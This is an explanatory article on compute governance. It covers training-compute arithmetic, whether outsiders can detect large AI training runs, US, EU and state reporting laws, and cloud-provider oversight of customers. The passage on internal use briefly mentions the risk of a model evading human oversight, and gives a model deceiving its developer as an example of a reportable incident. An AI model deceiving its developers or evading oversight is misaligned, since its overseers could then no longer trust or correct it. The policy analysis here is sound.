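# Compute governance and whether AI training runs can be detected from outside

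## Training runs, thresholds and what an outside observer could see

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the chips and computation that developers use to build it. Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, subsidize domestic computing facilities and, in some places, require developers to report their largest projects. Many further proposals assume that someone other than the developer can tell when a very large AI model is being trained. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the standard statement of this assumption in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that computing power, unlike data or algorithms, is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and that very few companies produce it. How much an outsider can detect depends heavily on the size of the training run and the outsider's vantage point.

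### What a training run uses

A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what output the model gives for an input. A large model has billions of them. To train a language model, the developer's software feeds it text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The software measures how badly the model predicted each next token, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this batch by batch, over trillions of tokens. Developers call the first large stage, on broad data, pretraining. Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model, including reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a task and the software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.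 Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs.

Training takes chips, time, electricity and a fast network. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large runs as using hundreds or thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. A cluster is a group of chips networked to work on one job, and a data center is the building or campus that houses it. The chips divide the work and exchange results constantly, so AI chips for data centers have much faster links to one another than gaming chips do. Developers have usually kept a run inside one cluster, though Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, notes that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses.

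The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. Each operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works. A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a legal duty or limit applies. A US executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Because a threshold applies to the total, even a slow cluster can cross it if it runs for long enough.

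### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on AI models for Earth observation, derives the 6 for one layer of a network. To pass one token forward, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so 2 FLOP. On the way back it computes how the error depends on the layer's inputs, another 2, and how the error depends on the parameters themselves, another 2. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI puts its training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP; by the formula, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

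The estimate is rough. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations component by component for three of Meta's Llama 2 models and got totals 12% to 20% higher than the formula's. That difference is small compared with the factor of ten between common thresholds, but it matters for runs near a threshold. A run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula could come to 1.08 × 10²⁶ by the fuller count. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should include only the active ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, halves the count for the T5 models for this reason.

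Reinforcement learning takes more compute than the usual training estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one forward pass to generate the text and another to score it with a reference model, which brings the total to about 10 if both models are the same size.

A more basic difficulty for an outsider is that only the developer knows N and D. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets out an alternative that starts from the hardware and the training time, which an observer might hope to learn without the developer's help.

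### From FLOP to chips to megawatts

Take the H100, an AI chip for data centers from the US company NVIDIA. It has become a unit of account: analysts state the capacity of mixed hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. NVIDIA lists its speed as 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) in the 16-bit number formats, with an asterisk. A datasheet from NVIDIA explains that the figure assumes sparsity, a mode that skips part of the arithmetic, and that the speed without it is half as much, about 989 teraFLOP/s. Chips in a large cluster fall well short of even that speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. A utilization of 40% is an assumption here, a round number for a well-run job. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip then delivers

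989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The size of a run divided by this figure gives the number of chips, and that number times 1.4 kilowatts gives the site's electrical load. Most legal and proposed thresholds fall within the range of the four sizes below.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Electrical load |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | about 2,900 | 4 MW |
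| 10²⁶ | about 29,000 | 41 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | about 146,000 | 205 MW |

The run at the top of the table fits into about 37 eight-chip servers. The run at the bottom needs a data center with a capacity above 100 MW, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 of these existed in 2023. A single method of observation is unlikely to work equally well for both runs.

The estimate of 1.4 kW per chip holds up fairly well. In *Estimation*, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power (700 watts for an H100) by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and the network, and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses, giving 1.45 kW. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kW for an eight-chip server, or 1.28 kW per chip before cooling, but the two estimates aren't independent because Epoch AI's multiplier comes from the same NVIDIA server. Actual power draw tends to be lower than the rating. In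 *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, Mytton reports that measured training loads never reached the manufacturer's maximum, and gives 75% of that maximum as a rule of thumb, with a wide spread. If that rule applied to the whole site, it would draw about 31 MW instead of 41 MW.

For three well-known models, the conversion comes within about a factor of two of Epoch AI's power figures. Epoch AI gives 22 MW for Llama 3.1-405B, against a converted 16 MW; 19 MW for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP), against 9 MW; and 110 MW for xAI's Grok 3 (3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP), against 143 MW. The gap is larger for MegaScale, a ByteDance run of 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which drew 9.4 MW, about six times the converted figure, presumably because the company used a great many chips and finished early. Spreading a run over more days lowers the power it needs. A developer who takes 200 days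 over a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 14,600 H100s and 20 MW, and Epoch AI finds that many runs already exceed 100 days.

Newer chips each draw more power but need less of it for the same work. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, NVIDIA's later GB200 consumes 1,200 watts per chip. Epoch AI estimates that a whole GB200 site needs 2.44 times the chips' rated power at its peak, or 2.9 kW per chip, about double the H100 figure. But Epoch AI also estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, so a run of fixed size needs roughly 29% less power with each year of progress. After two years, the 41 MW needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about 21 MW. Lower-precision arithmetic further reduces the power needed. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who could train entirely in 8-bit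 at the same utilization would need half the chips.

The power draw of the largest training runs has more than doubled every year, so these runs are becoming easier to notice. But a run that just crosses a fixed FLOP threshold fits into a smaller and smaller facility.

### The assumption as its proponents state it

Sastry and colleagues argue that the "physicality and resource intensity" of AI supercomputers makes them highly detectable. These clusters hold tens of thousands of chips, consume up to dozens of megawatts, and occupy buildings as large as several football fields. They also need heavy cooling equipment and a complicated process for permits and power. The paper calls compute excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if need be by unplugging it, whereas a published algorithm can be copied for free. Compute is quantifiable because chips come in countable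 units with known speeds, memory and bandwidth. Its supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, while NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-center GPUs, the main type of AI chip. Of compute, data, algorithms and talent, the paper rates only compute high on all four properties.

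A 2025 brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, repeats the four but puts another first, that compute is necessary, since the amount used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months for a decade. The Board's members are independent scientists, and the brief does not state a UN position. The Board is more cautious about detection. It claims only that physical resources are easier to monitor than data and algorithms, and this relative claim is much easier to defend than the statement that AI supercomputers are highly detectable.

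The proponents acknowledge limits. Sastry and colleagues say that an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, though probably at a significantly higher cost, and that spreading training over many sites could undermine detection. The Board warns that if geopolitical rivals lack cooperative access, verification (checking that a party's declarations are true and complete) would require hardware and software that can detect tampering, and joint audits to rule out secret backdoors. Expert estimates of what it would take to build checks into the chips themselves range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

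### Four claims in one word

"Detectable" can mean any of four things, and an observer may manage some of them and fail at the rest:

- An outsider can find the building.
- An outsider can count the chips inside it, or at least estimate their combined speed.
- An outsider can tell what the chips are doing: training a model, running one, or something unrelated to AI.
- An outsider can attribute a particular run to a developer and estimate its total FLOP.

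Sastry and colleagues list signs, such as floor space, power, cooling and permits, that can help an outside observer find a data center and, with some inference, estimate its capacity. These signs don't show what the chips are used for. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that locating a data center is not enough to identify the models on it, and that most large data centers hold general-purpose hardware. Even a site with AI hardware may not be training models. Epoch AI estimates that AI power demand divides about equally between training, experiments and inference. A 41 MW site full of H100s could be spending 100 days training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, or it could be answering customers' questions. Shavit adds that even at a known facility there is "no easily-observable difference" between training a model for social benefit and training one for crime, because the hardware is the same and only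 the code and data may differ.

Estimating the size of a training run is even harder. Sastry and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "quantifiability" to refer to the capacity of hardware, and that measures of the compute behind a particular model are not yet fully standardized. Capacity sets only an upper limit on the size of a run, because the same cluster might spend its 100 days on one large run, on two at once, or on hundreds of small experiments.

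A chip count still gives a useful upper limit on training compute. A site with 2,900 H100s could not reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, even if every chip ran at its full rated speed throughout. A reliable count can therefore rule out a run that large at the site in that time, though a count could hardly ever prove that such a run took place.

### Who could look, and from where

An outside observer is anyone other than the developer, and the candidates have very unequal access.

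| Observer | Access | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Its own hardware: who rents which chips, for how long, with what power use | The content of customers' work; developers that own their chips |
| Domestic regulator | Legal power to demand reports and records and to punish false ones | Anything outside its jurisdiction; developers that conceal a run |
| Foreign state | Satellites and other intelligence; site visits only by agreement | The inside of the building |
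| Independent researcher | Commercial satellite images, building permits, company publications | Legal powers and secret intelligence |

The cloud provider is the outside observer closest to the computation. According to Sastry and colleagues, most AI development takes place on rented chips, so a company such as Amazon or Microsoft often knows how much capacity a developer is using before any official does. To report what the chips are doing, though, the provider would have to monitor its customers' work, which raises privacy problems. Some developers, including Google and Meta, have their own data centers, where there is no outside provider to observe the work.

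A domestic regulator depends on what the law lets it ask for. Before the 2023 order, the US government typically learned of an advanced model when the company announced it. A foreign state cannot compel disclosure, but it may have better satellites than the public, and it can bargain for access. Shavit cites the START nuclear arms treaties as a precedent. Under them, Russia allowed random US inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was observing the same limits.

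Independent researchers have the least access, but much of the public knowledge about AI data centers comes from them. Epoch AI, for example, maintains an open database built from satellite images and permits. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) points out that everyone without direct access to the hardware, including grid operators, relies on models of its power use, and that those models rest on assumptions about how much power the chips draw during training.

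Detection also depends on what the observer already knows. A developer that declares a run to the authority or treaty partner entitled to know can give the place, date and FLOP total, and the observer then only has to check whether the power, chips and time are consistent with them. If the run is undeclared, the observer starts with none of this information. Shavit assumes an opponent that fits this case, a developer that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The observer then has to find the building, count the chips, recognize that they are being used for training and estimate the size of the run, all without help and while the developer tries to prevent it.

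## Laws that require developers to report large training runs

A government can learn of a training run without observing it if the law requires the developer to report the run and penalizes failure to do so. On this view, outside detection matters for treaties and foreign rivals, but a domestic regulator needs only a filing deadline and the power to investigate. Five measures rely on this idea to some degree: a 2023 US executive order, since revoked; the European Union's AI Act; and state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

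There is a good case for relying on developers to report their own training runs. Very few companies can carry out a 10²⁶ FLOP run. When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. That is few enough for a regulator to contact each one. Most developers train models to sell access to them, so a regulator who sees a powerful new product can ask how it was trained. A large run also leaves chip invoices, electricity bills and computer logs, and a company hiding the run from an authority with the power to demand records would have to hide or falsify those as well.

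Employees may also report violations. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people know their company has broken a reporting law, and each independently has a 2% chance per year of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one reports it within a year is 64%. With 200 people, it is 98%. These figures are probably too high because real colleagues don't decide independently: they share an employer, a financial stake and often an opinion of the regulator. Still, secrecy gets harder as more people know.

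Tax collection works in a similar way. Tax authorities can't watch people earn money, so they rely on returns, records and penalties. This works best when an employer or bank separately reports the same income, but most of the AI laws provide no such second source. The order and the AI Act require developers to report a training run, or a model that is about to cross a threshold, while the three state laws mostly require them to report on a model they are releasing.

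### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to directly requiring developers to report training. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security. The company had to describe its current and planned training and the measures protecting it. It also had to report who held the model's weights (its parameters) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences.

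Under a separate requirement, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Officials could have used this information to check developers' reports against known capacity. For example, they could have questioned a company that owned an enormous cluster but reported no training.

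The reporting threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second, was too high to cover every cluster capable of a reportable training run. At 40% utilization, about 29,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, but reaching the threshold takes about 101,000, or about half as many if the faster 8-bit speed counts. A company with 40,000 H100s could therefore have carried out a reportable run on a cluster that it had no duty to report. A cluster exactly at the threshold would finish such a run in 29 days at the same utilization. To include every cluster able to do it in 100 days, the threshold would have had to be about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

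BIS first sent a mandatory survey, on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September, it proposed a rule that would have made reporting routine. Each quarter, a company would have had to email BIS if it planned, within the next six months, to conduct a run above 10²⁶ operations or to acquire a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second. A notice due on April 15 would have covered plans up to October 15. The company would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. After filing a notice, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters. The rule would have applied to US companies, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. BIS estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying.

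The government would have had considerable power to investigate suspected violations of this rule. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the order, allows it to subpoena records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company of this size, but the executive who signs the answers may take the prison term seriously. To start investigating an undeclared run, however, the government would have needed grounds for suspicion from the cluster list, a cloud provider, an employee or its own knowledge of the industry.

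The scheme was never fully tested. When the rule was proposed, BIS noted that all or virtually all models in use fell below the threshold. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Two months earlier, the proposed rule was still unfinished, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

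### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as having the "high-impact capabilities" that bring extra duties if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Recital 112 explains that companies can know before a run ends that it will exceed the threshold, because they plan training and allocate the computing in advance. A company that notifies the Commission can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

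Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They must also keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI includes the training compute, the training time and the energy used. The Commission can demand this documentation. The provider produces these figures itself, but falsifying all three is harder than falsifying one because they have to be consistent with each other.

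If a developer does not notify the Commission of a model that qualifies, the Act allows the Commission to designate the model once it becomes aware of it. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may alert the Commission when it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions, and the alert must set out the facts and reasons. The Commission can then request documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to its source code if necessary. A developer that refuses the request or gives false answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

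The panel has no instruments of its own for finding data centers or measuring their activity. It would have to base any suspicions on what a product can do, company statements, or outside estimates of training compute such as Epoch AI's. The AI Act therefore relies partly on outside detection, though more of models than of training runs. The evidence doesn't have to establish the FLOP count, because the Commission can also designate a model on other criteria in Annex XIII, including benchmark performance and number of users.

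The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)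 Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds.

A developer thus falls under these laws once it begins a large enough run, but it does not have to announce the run. The main document is a transparency report, which the developer publishes on its website when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the laws define by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The report does not have to include the training compute, the training dates or the location of the chips. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

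| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| State body receiving reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Registration of developers | No | Yes, for large developers | Yes |
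| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million |

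The laws are all recent. Governor Newsom signed California's on September 29, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the consolidated text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

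New York's law comes closest to requiring a license. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's name, offices, major owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it every two years or when the information changes. A company could complete several training runs without mentioning any of them in its statement. But the state office that prescribes the form may require further information, so it could perhaps add a question about planned training without a new law.

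Penalties are low for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest "large" developer, while the maximum in the EU is 3% or more. Late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In California and New York, the penalty clauses cover only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report on deployment, but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

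The California statute gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company or demand its records. Only the Attorney General can sue, and would need a reason to do so. Before Illinois's bill became law, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. Checking for an unreported model is harder still, because there is no document to compare with the company's conduct.

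California's legislators anticipated part of this difficulty. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider "external verifiability", aiming for definitions that someone other than the developer can check. The current definition of a frontier model depends on a FLOP total that usually only the developer knows.

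### The federal contest over state law

Since the 2023 order was revoked, US federal oversight of frontier models has been voluntary. The Congressional Research Service says that Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, expands national-security oversight of "covered frontier models" without requiring licensing or clearance before release. No federal rule has replaced the quarterly notice of planned training.

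The Trump administration has also opposed state regulation. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override them with federal law. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* still described federal policy as politically contested. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws apply on their own terms unless Congress or a court overrides them.

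The state laws allow for a federal system. California's statute does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York also let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard on reporting incidents, and according to Morrison Foerster, Illinois extends this to risk mitigation and audits. The federal standard can be a guidance document, but in California and New York, a company that chooses to follow it breaks state law if it fails to comply, so voluntary guidance could become binding on that company. None of these provisions would restore advance notice of training, because the state laws never required it.

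### A model that never leaves the company

The hardest case for reporting laws is a model that a company trains and uses only internally, for instance to write software or speed up its own AI research. There are still few possible developers, and an authority can demand records if it has a reason to. But without a product for regulators or customers to notice, the authority lacks the most obvious reason.

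The proposed federal rule would have applied to this case in full, because a planned run above 10²⁶ operations triggered the notice whatever the company intended to do with the model. The AI Act mostly would not apply, because its duties fall on providers that place models on the EU market, and Article 2 exempts research and development before that point. Under Recital 97, the duties also should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The scope of that exemption is arguable. If a company uses a large unreleased model to generate the training data for a smaller one it sells, the Commission could reasonably claim that the large model was essential to the product.

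The state laws do not require a transparency report for a model used only internally. Giving the model to an outside firm for testing does not count as deployment either. Supporters can respond that the laws also include duties on internal use, whistleblower rules and, in Illinois, audits.

**Duties on internal use.** A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company sends the state a summary of any assessment it has made of those risks. In California the company can set the other schedule itself, while in New York the state's office has to agree to it. The company must also report a critical safety incident, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if the model has never been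 on sale. An honest company would find it difficult to leave an advanced internal model out of its summaries altogether. But because the summaries describe risk, a company could write a truthful one without giving the model's size, the date of the run or the number of models it covers. The state also keeps the summaries confidential, so outside researchers can't compare them with what they know about the company's data centers. The California Legislature's analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public.

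California's law also has a gap for companies with little revenue. A well-funded laboratory that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP but sells nothing may earn less than $500 million a year. Unless its affiliates' revenue puts it over that threshold, it is a "frontier developer" but not a "large frontier developer", and it does not have to provide a framework or summaries. It must still report incidents, but the statute sets no civil penalty if it fails to. The revenue test spares small firms paperwork but, as a side effect, exempts the kind of company most likely to leave its best model unreleased.

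California forbids frontier developers to punish or silence certain whistleblowers who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state Attorney General or a federal authority. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It generally excludes other employees who could say how large a training run was, such as the engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster or the accountant who pays its electricity bill. Late amendments also removed contractors. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, which fills much of the gap when a company hides something it should have filed. It does little for employees who disclose a lawful run that nobody had to report.

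A large developer in California must also maintain an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly reports to officers and directors. Illinois has the same arrangement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents as an advance on California's law, although California's law already contains it. The firm notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The EU's AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive, which protects people who report infringements of the Act.

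**Audits.** Only Illinois will require outside audits. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and also assesses the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The company must grant access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read them on site without taking copies. The company must then publish a redacted report within 30 days. A draft of California's law would have required similar audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the enacted version has none. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois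 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

An auditor could find a hidden run by comparing the company's total computing capacity with the work it declares. For example, 100,000 H100s running all year at 40% utilization deliver about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so an undeclared run of 10²⁶ would take up 8% of the year's computing. To notice it, the auditor would need records that account for more than nine-tenths of the chips' time, and would have to trust that nobody had relabeled the run as inference or small experiments. The Act does not require this comparison. The auditor tests compliance with listed duties, the developer pays the fee, and a company that denies being a large frontier developer will not hire an auditor at all. This last problem mainly concerns secretive newcomers, because the well-known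 developers have public frontier models and cannot plausibly deny their status.

Relying on the developer therefore works reasonably well for a known company with a public product, a large staff and much to lose from being caught lying. It works much less well for an internal model, and only the revoked federal order would have required advance notice of training one. The assumed observer in the table below is the person or body whose knowledge each law depends on.

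| Law | Assumed observer | How an undeclared run could come to light | Is a purely internal run reportable as such? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule (revoked; never final) | The developer; owners of large clusters | Cluster reports, cloud providers, subpoenas and inspections | Yes, before it starts |
| EU AI Act | The provider of the model; the scientific panel as a backstop | Expert alerts, Commission requests for information, employees | Generally no |
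| California SB 53 | The developer; its safety staff | Employees, incident reports, a suit by the Attorney General | No; large developers summarize the risks |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Incident reports, questions from the new office | No; large developers register and summarize the risks |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer; from 2028 also a paid auditor | Audits, employees, incident reports | No; large developers summarize the risks, and an auditor checks compliance |

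## Cloud providers as observers of their customers' training

Under most reporting laws, the regulator has nothing to compare with the developer's own account. But when a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also has a record, because to bill the developer it must know how many chips it supplied and for how long. The provider is a separate company, and it also runs the building, the network and the power supply.

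*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using cloud providers' position as observers. It compares them to banks, which must identify their customers and keep records to prevent money laundering, and to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding. Providers would similarly secure their data centers, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, check customers' claims against those records, and cut off customers who break the rules.

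### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several. They found that providers already collect most of the information a regulator would need, because they use it for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
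| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, training data, settings | No; providers normally can't inspect them | Not applicable |

Chip count and duration give an upper limit on the FLOP a customer could have used. The network layout shows which chips could have worked together on one job, since conventional training needs fast links between them. Power use helps to distinguish busy chips from idle ones, though it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Internet traffic helps to distinguish training from answering users' questions, because a conventional training run exchanges very little data with the internet, while a service for users exchanges data all day.

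Suppose a provider's records show that one customer rented 4,000 eight-chip H100 servers, all on the same fast network, for 95 days. That is 32,000 chips for 8.208 million seconds. At their full 16-bit speed, they could have performed

32,000 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 8.208 × 10⁶ s ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

At 40% utilization, the total is about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 US order. Any average utilization above 38.5% would have put the customer over the threshold, and that level is ordinary for a well-run job, so the provider can't tell from the bill alone whether the customer crossed it. If the chips' counters showed that they had averaged 25% of their maximum 16-bit speed, the total would have been about 6.5 × 10²⁵, and the provider could rule out a run above the threshold.

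A provider can tell from the bill alone that a smaller rental stayed below the threshold. Over the same 95 days, 6,000 H100s could perform at most 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if the customer trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at full speed.

Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. That seems too high, because the same assumptions give about 38,000 at the chip's 16-bit speed. A provider that looked only at customers with 60,000 chips or more would overlook a customer with 32,000.

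Because a bill covers all of a customer's jobs together, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider ask large customers to declare what they are doing. The provider would then check each declaration against measurements of the cluster and follow up on doubtful cases. They think providers can probably recognize large-scale pretraining this way, but expect it to be harder when a customer disguises the work. Other researchers hope to solve that problem partly with added measuring devices.

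### Know-your-customer proposals

A regulator can learn little from any of this unless the provider knows who the customer is. Banks call the necessary checks "know your customer", or KYC. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends that the US government set up a KYC scheme for companies that rent out AI compute, as Microsoft had already proposed. The scheme is meant to give officials early warning of advances in AI. The paper also suggests pairing it with export rules that would deny large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations under trade restrictions.

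Few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so the provider could examine each of these customers closely. Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks carry out on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owner.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report to the government when one of those customers trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record-keeping to domestic customers, since otherwise the government would learn more about foreign developers' rented compute than about American developers'.

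The proposal appears never to have become final. A year or so after President Trump revoked the order behind the training reports, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, was still arguing for a KYC regime that did not yet exist. The proposals in *Governing Through the Cloud* have not been adopted either. No US law requires cloud providers in general to report large training runs by their customers.

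### The 2026 rule on remote access

The United States has instead approached cloud computing through export controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips, but for several years they could apparently rent them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centers serving this demand helped make Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand some of the largest importers of AI chips.

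In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued an interim final rule to stop companies from using rented compute to get around the controls. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if only the customer's ultimate parent is based there.

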